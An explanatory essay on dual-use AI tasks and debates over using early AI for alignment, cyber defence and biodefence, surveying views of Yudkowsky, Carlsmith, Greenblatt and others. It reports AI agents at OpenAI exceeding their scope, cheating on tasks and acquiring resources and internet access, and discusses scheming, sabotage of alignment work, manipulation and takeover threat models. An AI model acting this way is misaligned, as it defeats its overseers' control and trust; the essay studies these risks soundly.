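# Dual-use AI tasks: when the useful capability is the dangerous one

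## What these tasks are and why plans for early AI depend on them

A dual-use AI task requires an ability that could also do great harm. Four such tasks matter most in plans for advanced AI: researching AI, defending software, protecting populations from disease, and advising governments. Planners want AI to do these tasks early because they hope the results will make later, stronger systems safer. Critics reply that an AI good enough to do them is already cause for concern. Much of the disagreement is about how closely the useful ability is linked to the dangerous one, which may differ from task to task.

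Software security offers the clearest example. In early 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes how they gave the model the source code in a container with no internet connection and asked it to find a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that someone could abuse. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet connections.

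When a run succeeds, the model writes a bug report with steps for reproducing the fault and a proof-of-concept *exploit*, a working way to abuse it. A developer needs this information to write a *patch*, the change that removes the flaw, and OpenBSD now has one. The same report would have given a criminal who got it first most of what they needed for an attack.

### The four jobs

*Capabilities research* aims to make AI systems able to do more, while *alignment research* aims to make them reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes fully automated alignment research as AI generating ideas, criticising them, running the informative experiments and interpreting the results. An AI that can do this can probably do a good deal of capabilities research too. It could also sabotage the alignment work or shape a successor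 to suit its own aims.

Cyber defence consists of finding vulnerabilities and patching them before attackers exploit them. Attackers also start by looking for vulnerabilities. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, uses identifying a vulnerability as its example of an ability that serves either side.

Biodefence includes early warning of outbreaks, planning the response, and developing diagnostics and medicines. OpenAI opened its biology model to approved government partners for these uses, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The model needs to reason over biological data and guide laboratory experiments. OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that the same abilities could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological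 threats, or help skilled people build weapons.

Strategic advice means helping governments and companies forecast, negotiate and decide. Carlsmith's examples include finding deals that leave both sides better off and designing commitments that each side can verify. Good advice depends on knowing what people want, what they fear and what they will believe, and an AI with that knowledge could use it to manipulate them.

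### Three ways of sharing

Each of these jobs requires a *shared capability*, one that both a protective job and a harmful act require. *Capability* here means what an AI system can do when it, or whoever directs it, tries. The protective job and the harmful act can share a skill, an output, or a body of knowledge, and the precautions differ depending on which they share.

Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching software flaws also made it better at exploiting them. They attribute its security abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy; Anthropic did not train it specifically to attack software. The paper's figures show, however, that a model can have much of the defensive skill and very little of the offensive skill. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was good at finding and fixing flaws, but it turned the ones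 it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, the next model, produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

The bug report is a shared output, meaning that the same document is useful to anyone who has it. Alignment research also produces shared outputs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, observes that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general AI progress. His example in *An Alien Mind* (2026) is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and was also key to making the early AI assistants. Even a perfectly supervised AI that worked only on alignment could therefore produce results that speed up capabilities research.

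Knowledge is the hardest of these to contain. OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that defensive and offensive security work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. When a flaw is made public, defenders learn what to patch and attackers learn where to look. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Mythos Preview cut the time from disclosure to working exploit from weeks to hours. Alignment research also draws on sensitive subjects, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. An AI that was never trained on these subjects might be safer, but Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that building one would depart substantially from the usual practice of training on internet text.

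Defenders can keep an output confidential for a time, though they cannot withdraw knowledge that is already public. Carlini and colleagues, for example, withheld the details of the flaws because over 99% of them were still unpatched. A skill, by contrast, stays in the model, where it is available to the model itself and to any user the developer's safeguards fail to stop.

### Misuse, takeover and disposition

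The danger can come from people who use an AI system to cause serious harm (*misuse danger*) or from an AI system that itself acts to gain power against human wishes (*takeover danger*). Developers organise their safety work around roughly this division. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for instance, has one heading for preventing dangerous use of its models and another for ensuring that the models do not cause harm autonomously. Restricting who can access an AI system protects better against misuse than against takeover, because in a takeover the danger comes from the system itself.

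Pachocki expects the boundary between these dangers to blur. He argues that an agent trained and instructed to do harm may go beyond what its operator intended, and that some agents will pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. The distinction is still useful because a remedy often works against only one of the dangers.

A capability also differs from a *disposition*, which is what an AI system tends to do with its capabilities, including when no one is checking. A 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, illustrates the difference. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to a rule against tricking people into helping them, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training. Presumably they could have tried deception too. A test of capability alone would not have revealed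 which limits they would respect.

### The plan

*Early advanced AI* means the first AI systems able to do most of the work in a field such as AI research or security. Several developers hope to use these systems to work on the problems that later systems will raise. They would do much of the alignment research while also helping to protect society by securing software and preparing defences against pathogens.

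OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states this plan and sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. The company reports that it has reached an interim goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

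OpenAI expects safety benefits because it says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", using the same skills for both jobs. Similarly, Pachocki sees the need for defences against other AI as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. But OpenAI also says that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully drives its own improvement, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

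Carlsmith argues against leaving safety work to people alone by describing two feedback loops. In one, AI labour speeds up capabilities research, which produces better AI labour. In the other, AI labour improves safety, which allows developers to use more capable AI labour without losing control of it. If only the first loop runs, human safety researchers fall behind, and developers can then protect against the risk only by holding back for as long as those researchers need. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large top-tier research teams in fields that include weapons development and AI itself, so the time for catching up may be short.

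There is some early evidence that AI can help make AI safer. Anthropic has had AI agents carry out alignment post-training, which is extra training meant to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the results early positive signals. The paper also says that the training may have damaged abilities Anthropic did not measure, and that Anthropic had not tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

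Plans differ in how much they rely on AI. Carlsmith's milestone is AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of the best human experts, and he stresses that people could still be supervising and evaluating the work at that point. *Deference* goes further and means letting AI systems do nearly all the work and make most decisions on a matter, without humans being able to check the work. A plan that ends in deference needs much stronger assurance about the AI's dispositions than one in which people can catch its errors.

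### The central argument

The worry about all this has a simple form. Let J be any one of the four jobs.

1. The plan needs early AI to do job J.
2. Doing J well takes capability C.
3. A system with capability C can also cause catastrophe, through misuse or by its own action.

So a system good enough for the plan cannot be safe merely because it is weak.

The argument is valid as long as C is the same capability in premises 2 and 3. This is easy to get wrong because a phrase like "cyber capability" covers both finding flaws and building exploits, and Opus 4.6 was good at the first but poor at the second. If a job requires only finding flaws and the catastrophe requires building exploits, the argument fails for that job.

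Suppose AI systems lie on a single scale of capability, where *u* is the lowest level at which a system can do the job well and *d* is the lowest level at which it could cause catastrophe. Premises 2 and 3 together amount to *d* ≤ *u*, which means that any system capable enough to be useful is also capable enough to be dangerous. If instead *u* < *d*, systems from *u* up to *d* can do the job well without being able to cause catastrophe. For takeover danger, Carlsmith calls this range the "sweet spot", where AI could radically improve safety but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He is not confident that it will exist, or that it will last long if it does.

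Because countermeasures count, *d* depends on more than the AI itself, and better security and monitoring raise it. *d* also differs between the two dangers, since a model far too weak to seize power may be strong enough to help a burglar. Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would be capable of expert-level alignment research. This implies *u* ≤ *d*, the converse of the inequality the argument needs. Anyone who accepts both inequalities must conclude that the two thresholds are equal and that there is no sweet spot.

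A commenter on *AI for AI safety* calls the single scale an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Real systems are more capable at some tasks than others, and much of the factual dispute over each job is about how large those differences can be.

Premise 3 also needs its own evidence, because a high score on a security test doesn't show that a system can cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is only weak evidence against premise 3, which concerns what a system *can* do, since safeguards or slow-moving attackers may explain why no catastrophe followed this one launch. But it is a reason not to infer the premise directly from benchmark scores.

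Even if all three premises are true, they don't imply that the system will cause a catastrophe or that no one can use it safely. Many surgeons and pilots could kill people and do not. The premises do imply that safety has to come from the system's dispositions, limits on who can use it, or the strength of the defences around it, rather than from the system being too weak to do harm. The argument also doesn't compare the plan with its alternatives, and going without a powerful defensive AI is less attractive if an attacker is about to have one.

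### Where the five main views part

Five views about relying on early AI respond to this argument at different points, and some of them are compatible.

People who hold the most pessimistic view accept every premise and add that no other source of safety will be ready in time. They conclude that an AI able to do these jobs would already be too dangerous, so the plan should be abandoned. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this view. Joe Rogero stated it in the title of a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. As Carlsmith reads them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long pessimistic about alignment, think the necessary progress must come from enhanced human researchers, probably during a long pause in AI development.

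Others accept the conclusion but find it much less alarming. They argue that if danger comes from a system's dispositions rather than its capabilities, a strong system with good dispositions can do the work, and plans should never have relied on the system being weak. This argument addresses the danger of takeover directly, but it addresses misuse only to the extent that the system refuses harmful requests. In both cases, it depends on whether anyone can check the dispositions of a system that may behave differently when unobserved.

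A *narrow model* is one that developers train for, or limit to, one kind of task, while a *general agent* plans and acts over many steps on many kinds of task. The hope is that narrow models are enough for the job and that only a general agent could cause the catastrophe, which would weaken the link between premises 2 and 3. Carlsmith lends this some support. He suggests that alignment research may not require much awareness of the wider situation, and that the components of dangerous agency need not occur together.

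A fourth group would leave the capability intact and control who gets it first. *Differential access* means giving vetted defenders a capability earlier, or in fuller form, than everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. If this works, defenders will have patched the important targets by the time attackers have a similar tool, making premise 3 false, or at least less true, of misuse. Whether it works depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. Differential access does little about an AI with bad aims of its own, except leave it fewer weak systems to break into.

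Finally, some people propose following the example of biology, where governments and institutions already oversee *dual-use research of concern*, the US policy term for life-science research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. Supporters of this approach can accept all three premises, because they would review and supervise the hazardous work itself, however capable the human or AI doing it is.

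## The view that an AI able to do these jobs is already too dangerous

The people who hold this view most firmly work at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they worry much more about AI takeover than about misuse. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the case in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, restated the case for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

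Yudkowsky sets a low standard for alignment. He would settle for a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a century in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claims that people are not on course to do it in time, with existing methods, on the first attempt at a dangerous level of capability. He argues that there would be no second attempt because a failure at that level would kill everyone.

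### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky judges any plan for using early AI by whether it stops the next developer. He supposes that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, so one careful company with a safe AI is not enough. In his view, someone has to perform a *pivotal act*, a task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, and says it would take slightly more power than is needed.

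He then argues that no weak AI could perform such an act. If people already knew how, they could do it now, but they can't, partly because their opponents are about as capable as they are. So the AI has to contribute a plan that people could not have found. But then people don't know enough to trace all the plan's consequences, so they can't make it safe by checking it first. He writes that an AI whose plans people can fully check is "much weaker than humans in that domain". Safety then has to come from the AI's goals. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working.

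This gives him two replies to anyone who proposes using AI only for some task X. He can say that X takes dangerous abilities after all, or that X is safe but would not stop the next developer from destroying the world. For alignment research, the pessimists mostly say that the AI would be too dangerous. The second reply fits cyber defence better, because current models already find software flaws very well and have not taken over, but secure software will not stop somebody else from building a lethal AI. That objection is about how much secure software achieves, so it has little force against people who want it as one protection among several.

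In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity. But he thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, so no single act has to be enough. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow. He adds that a developer strong enough to burn the world's GPUs could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see such a developer as a threat to their existence.

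If he is right, an AI needs much less capability to be useful than Yudkowsky assumes. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous writer lc (2026) reports that Yudkowsky considers such contributions woefully insufficient. lc also complains that the term "pivotal act" makes the necessary AI sound stronger than it has to be. MIRI's present support for a treaty makes this complaint harder to dismiss. If governments can hold back dangerous AI for decades, a weak AI that helped persuade legislators would have done something important. Yudkowsky accepted in 2022 that powerful actors could delay the deadline if they all refrained from building dangerous AI, though he thought that only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software could remove it.

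### Danger in the plan itself

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in 2023 that having the AI write plans and leaving people to carry them out would not avoid the problem, because the danger is in the plans.

Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He expects that executing the plan would very probably kill everyone. A goal that difficult usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan for almost any goal is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and eliminating threats. Human bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources. People are also a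 threat, since they could build a rival AI. The argument doesn't require malice or self-awareness, because Bensinger places the danger "in the cognitive work."

However, nobody draws plans at random, and a model that learned from human writing might produce the sort of plan a person would write, in which everyone survives. Bensinger answers that current methods are on track to produce systems closer to the random draw than to a civilisation of brilliant humans. He points out that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model need not resemble a cloud. Most of the argument rests on his expectation about what current methods will produce. He also concedes that a safer kind of system is possible, one that would draw from a much narrower range of plans that are powerful enough to save the world but far less dangerous.

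Events in 2026 gave Bensinger some support. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These agents were far from able to emulate a brain, yet they sought the kinds of things that Bensinger says most ambitious plans include. However, according to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face incident followed a rule against tricking people, which one would not expect from plans drawn at random.

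### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

Rogero applies the worry to alignment research. His 2025 post is part of *Against Muddling Through*, a series arguing against plans that have AIs do most of the alignment work. He starts from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. In it, AIs outperform the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields, and judge evidence better than groups of experts do.

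Rogero says this is already an extreme level of competence. AIs also run fast and in great numbers, and he thinks competence, speed and numbers together could be enough to take over the world. He doesn't press this claim, because he expects trouble even from a somewhat weaker system. He thinks an AI smart enough to solve alignment will probably also be able to question why it should do so.

Rogero thinks such an AI would be extremely likely to notice if its own goals differed even somewhat from people's. Any set of human instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities. An AI that asked about every one of them would never get anything done, and an AI that asked only about the substantial ones would need good judgement about which those are. So an AI fit for the job has to be good at reconciling competing values, and would probably be good at reconciling its own. It would also spend years on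 the job thinking about the deep motives of AIs and what they imply.

The remaining option is to use a weaker AI. Rogero quotes a colleague who describes the sweet spot as an AI able to solve alignment but incapable of "either defeating humanity or designing a successor that can". The requirement about a successor makes this much harder to satisfy, because an expert in alignment research is likely to know a lot about building AI. Rogero thinks that this range of ability, if it exists at all, is small and hard to hit with current tools, and that the leading companies would overshoot it. In a later post, he considers Greenblatt's supposition that a company spends 5% of its resources on reducing takeover risk. He argues that this level of spending would produce a highly capable, misaligned AI even if alignment were no harder than capabilities.

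How quickly developers would pass the range depends on how AI progresses. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks that sudden large leaps now look unlikely, so people would have time to use huge amounts of AI labour to align the next generation. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* replies to him. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a more worrying possibility, in which progress is gradual and predictable until AI can do research autonomously, then jumps to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it. In that case, developers could infer little from steady progress so far about how long the useful period would last.

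The step about self-knowledge has a more basic weakness. An AI that understands its own motives has a reason to rebel only if those motives are bad. If they are good, understanding them does no harm and may help.

### What counts as solving alignment

Greenblatt objected in the comments, asking why Rogero assumed that the AI's goals would be misaligned. Rogero answered that the plan already assumes this, because if people knew how to make a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need that AI to solve alignment.

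That reply works only if there is a single alignment problem. Greenblatt thinks it may be much easier to align AIs that are just capable enough to take over safety research than to align wildly superhuman ones. People would align the less capable AIs, which would then work on aligning the superhuman ones. The plan is not circular, because the second problem would remain after people had solved the first.

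Yudkowsky and Soares reject this sort of plan in their book. They distinguish two versions of *superalignment*, the industry's name for using AI to align much smarter AI. In the weak version, AI helps people read the inner workings of other AIs. They agree that a relatively unintelligent AI could help with this, but say that understanding those workings is not a plan for alignment, just as knowing what happens inside atoms is not a plan for a reactor that doesn't melt down. In the strong version, AI does all the alignment work. They argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, that it would take one "smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", and that nobody could trust an AI like that before solving alignment.

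*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that this view asserts an impossibility without much argument. People trust one another in some contexts and not in others, and the same may be true of AIs. The reviewer thinks AI developers are more like a government that wants an army that won't stage a coup than like the builders of a reactor. Many tests give moderately promising evidence about the soldiers, but it is hard to know whether their training will hold in circumstances that no test has covered.

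These jobs also may not require genius. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes starting with AI agents that people can trust with research tasks lasting about a year. Those agents would build a slightly more capable and trustworthy successor, which would build the next, so that no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

A defender of the book replied that an AI trustworthy enough for a year of research would already be something like a solution to the alignment problem. He also pointed out that the risk of losing alignment compounds with each step. If each step independently preserves alignment with probability *p*, then *n* steps preserve it with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% a step, the chance falls below half after 35 steps. The calculation leaves out any repairs that later systems might make and any hidden flaw that makes every later step worse.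 With or without these effects, the first system in the chain must be really aligned, and not merely too weak to do damage.

Much of the disagreement between Rogero and Greenblatt comes from their different definitions of alignment. Rogero means that an AI steers entirely by human values and would still do so after reflection. His model for this is *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Greenblatt's standard is weaker. He wants AIs that robustly pursue the intended aims when people defer to them on safety research, which means not scheming and making an honest effort on work that is hard to check. An imperfect but honest research assistant would meet this standard. Under Rogero's definition, an AI that falls short is an opponent, and people are safe from it only while it is weak. He writes that it makes no difference to the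 outcome whether an AI is 10% or 15% aligned.

Greenblatt's definition seems right for the plan, since the AI's job is to do research faithfully, not to govern the universe. But adopting it doesn't refute the pessimists. Yudkowsky asks for even less than Greenblatt and still expects failure, and Rogero argues that nobody knows how to put specific goals into a weak AI any more than into a strong one. Greenblatt thinks that AIs at this level are reasonably likely not to scheme even without special effort, and that such effort could improve the odds substantially. The remaining disagreement is a factual one about what training produces.

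### Whether partial help counts

Greenblatt partly agrees with Rogero's title. He does not think people could hand over all safety work to AIs that are too weak to rebel. If people deferred to misaligned AIs on that work, he says, those AIs would be able to take over "almost by definition". But he claims that weaker AIs can do a lot of helpful work under human control, and that this work makes it easier to align the first AIs that people would defer to. Another commenter noted that the AIs need not be ignorant of their own misalignment for this to work. Rogero replied that an AI smart enough to solve alignment is probably also smart enough to escape control. He doesn't believe weaker AIs can make meaningful progress on alignment at all.

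Whether human-level labour can solve alignment depends on what sort of problem it is. One reader of Rogero's post compared it to an excavation, where enough shovels will clear sand but no number of them will get through bedrock. The reader expected sand over bedrock, with plenty of progress on small problems and none on the deepest ones.

Christiano is more hopeful that AI can help with alignment research. He predicted in 2022 that AI would be able to generate ideas, recognise problems with them and propose changes, at least in a small way, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, he thought, it should be greatly accelerating alignment research too. But he grants that the basic difficulty remains, since if humans don't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AIs would.

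He also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check the work. He says that in virtually every field, verifying a result is much easier than producing it. lc offers security research as an example. AI models are much better at it than he is, but as of April 2026 he could understand almost everything they did if they explained it. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that people might need months or years to understand the design behind a pivotal act, which is longer than they would have.

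Security is a favourable case, though, because researchers can run an exploit to see whether it works. There is no comparable test for a claim that a training method will keep a far more capable future model honest. The online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book call it extremely unlikely that researchers could tell honest solutions from traps. Christiano's rule probably holds for much everyday alignment work, such as running experiments or catching models that cheat. It is much less reliable for the final judgement that a stronger system is safe to build.

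Checking is also harder if the AI can manipulate the people doing it. Yudkowsky appears to expect that an AI capable of a pivotal act would be very good at manipulation. Christiano replies that developers train AIs mainly for research and give them tools designed for it, so they could well become superhuman at research before they become superhuman at persuasion. This reply works only if abilities can develop separately. *AGI Ruin* denies that the abilities that matter can do so, and Yudkowsky gives the example that a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. lc thinks this has turned out to be wrong in the relevant sense, because companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills and those skills improve much faster than the rest. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that a company can get a little ahead in one area, but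 that the big gains come from improving a model at everything, and that models remain poor at the conceptual research alignment needs most.

Looking back over the four years, lc concludes that Christiano's forecasts have held up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected developers to train AIs on many small tasks and then combine those skills in large projects alongside people, which is roughly what happened. Another commenter thought the gap between the two men was not huge. The record so far can't directly test a prediction about AIs capable of taking over, because it concerns AIs that were not.

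Christiano has not become less worried. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping such a system under control. He hopes AIs will find the solution while AI-driven progress is accelerating, which Rogero and Yudkowsky say people should not count on.

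### What its holders want instead

MIRI wants the work to stop. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and it calls for an aggressive policy response. MIRI also publishes a draft treaty alongside the book. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* supports the same conclusion without relying on a theory of how AIs behave. It argues that companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, admit that they can't solve it themselves, and propose to rely on a technique that nobody has used.

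The research would then fall to enhanced humans, which is where MIRI's leaders put their hope. Rogero has considered using AI to help with the enhancement, but says this benefit would not justify letting the companies continue. He might favour using narrow AIs for it if a treaty could define them without leaving enormous loopholes. This exception is significant because it allows that some AI could safely contribute to solving alignment, provided it does so by helping to produce better human researchers.

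Relying on a halt is also risky. Christiano noted in 2022 that it requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to defect was smaller. lc is more optimistic that governments could enforce one. He argues that training frontier models takes so much hardware and so many people that governments could prevent it for more than two years if they were serious.

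The events of 2026 have made MIRI's leaders more insistent. In September, Soares urged immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026). In October, he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at over 50%, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reported his call for limits on the development of advanced AI. Christiano now also wants a pause, but a more limited one. He told Patel that the companies should stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

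## The view that danger lies in dispositions, not capabilities

Some people accept that the four jobs require capabilities that could also cause a catastrophe. They think this doesn't rule out safety, but means that safety has to come from the AI's dispositions. People already think about surgeons this way. A surgeon may know exactly where a murderer would cut, but people trust surgeons because of what they are disposed to do, and nobody tries to make surgery safer by teaching surgeons less anatomy.

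A shared capability makes an AI too dangerous to build only on the further premise that nobody can give such an AI good dispositions in time. Yudkowsky and Rogero argue for that premise, so pointing out that it is needed doesn't refute them, but the argument from shared capability doesn't establish it.

The comparison with surgeons makes this view look a little stronger than it is. Surgeons work in front of colleagues, who would probably notice a murder, and few surgeons have anything to gain from one, so their good record is partly due to their circumstances and partly to their character. Carlsmith, who now works on the values of Anthropic's Claude models, takes both into account.

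### Motives and options

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith describes the conditions that must hold before an AI tries to take power. It must be able to make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see that power would help. It must care about some outcome far enough ahead for power to be useful. And seeking power must be its best option, judged by its own motives. Carlsmith expects useful AI agents to meet the conditions about planning and caring more or less by default, but he is much less sure about the last condition.

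His example is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money (her *ambition*), how much she objects to what she would have to do to get it (*inhibition*), how bad failure would be for her (*failure-aversion*), and how good her honest alternative is (*satisfaction*). It also depends on her chance of success.

One can write this as a formula. Let *A* be the value she puts on success, *F* the value she puts on failure, *I* the cost to her of doing the deed, *S* the value of staying honest, and *p* the probability of success. She steals if

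*pA* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*.

Suppose an AI considering a takeover has *A* = 100, *F* = −100, *I* = 20 and *S* = 60, numbers invented to show how the parts interact. It rebels only if *p* is above 90%, so it works honestly with a 50% chance of success and rebels with a 95% chance, although its motives are the same in both cases. If *S* were at least as large as *A*, it would stay honest even when success was certain.

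Carlsmith calls shaping an AI's motives *motivation control* and shaping its options *option control*. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by making it difficult. He thinks people who work on alignment have focused too much on the extremes, where an AI is either trustworthy with any amount of power, as hardly any human would be, or safe however bad its motives are.

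Capability still matters on this view, because a disposition that is good enough in a weak AI may not be good enough in a strong one. In the formula, a more capable AI has a higher *p*, so the risk of failure restrains it less. It also has more routes to power, so its inhibitions are less likely to rule out all of them. If it could take over easily by many routes, people's safety would depend almost entirely on whether it preferred having taken over to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk assumes roughly this situation. He finds the situation disturbingly plausible, but thinks people may well be able to avoid it, partly by using somewhat weaker AIs to guard the stronger ones.

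AIs in the sweet spot are useful but unable to disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls the range beyond it the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Nobody can test that choice directly, because a real test would give an AI a real chance to take over.

Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He doesn't think it is always hard. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. For an AI, he proposes four steps:

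1. Make the AI follow instructions in situations where disobedience would be harmless.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour.
3. Make sure that the behaviour carries over to situations where it could do catastrophic harm.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

He expects the instructions to be comparatively easy to write, since most reasonable instructions already forbid sabotage and takeover. He worries most about faking, because a *scheming* AI, one that pretends to share people's aims while waiting for a chance at power, would behave just like a trustworthy one.

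### Deferring to the weakest AI that can do the job

If good dispositions are harder to secure in stronger AIs, developers should give the work to the weakest AI that can do it well. Greenblatt argued this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He would defer only to AIs that are slightly above the minimum level needed to automate safety research and strategy, and not qualitatively smarter than the top human experts. He offers this plan for developers who have nearly run out of time, but he would much rather gain more time and says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks".

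This plan doesn't require an AI too weak to take over, unlike plans that depend on the sweet spot. Greenblatt still prefers weaker AIs because he thinks they are less likely to have bad aims. People can also oversee a weaker AI's work more easily, which should make it easier to train the AI to pursue their interests when a task is hard to check. Weaker AIs are safer to use for the supervised work that prepares for the handover.

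Greenblatt mostly dismisses the worry that weaker AIs would work too slowly, because AIs at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people. A stronger AI might work 500 times faster than people instead of 20 times, but people would still need at least a few months to make the handover safe, and he expects those months to be the bottleneck. The first AIs could also decide whether to hand over to faster successors.

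A more serious difficulty is the order in which abilities arrive. The AIs need good judgement on confusing questions where feedback is poor, and companies have no strong commercial reason to train for that. If this judgement comes late, the AIs may already be vastly superhuman at other things. Greenblatt is particularly concerned about learning. A top human expert can learn a new field from little data. An AI that learned as efficiently, but from far more data than anyone meets in a lifetime, could soon be very superhuman. He guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident. He says he has no particular solution if AIs good enough for the job turn out to be extremely powerful as well.

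### What "aligned enough" requires

Besides making an honest effort on work that is hard to check, Greenblatt's AIs would have to be *corrigible* to some group of people, meaning that they follow the group's orders, are honest with it, let it change their rules, and don't manipulate it. They also must not seek power for themselves. As a baseline, he suggests that the result should be as acceptable as if relatively virtuous safety researchers were doing the work.

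This standard leaves long-run questions about how to govern the world to people. The AIs also wouldn't need to settle the disputes that divide human experts. He thinks judgement comparable to that of either Nate Soares of MIRI or Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, would probably be good enough, although the two disagree a great deal.

The standard is still demanding, because the good behaviour has to last. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, which gives each copy a decade or two of working time with hardly any human intervention. The copies could collectively drift from their original aims, or persuade themselves of something false and stop listening to objections. He therefore wants AIs that would still endorse their aims after thinking hard about them, and that watch one another for signs of drift.

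An AI that sincerely wants to help could still build a more capable successor too early and lose control of it. Greenblatt thinks that if developers carry on as they are, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that lack the necessary alignment, wisdom or competence than from AIs that scheme. For a careful developer with months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. His proposal makes the large assumption that people have dealt with scheming separately.

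### How the first generation might improve the next

The first AIs need not be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors better. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points where this holds the "Basin of Good Deference". Inside it, each generation builds a successor that is more aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation.

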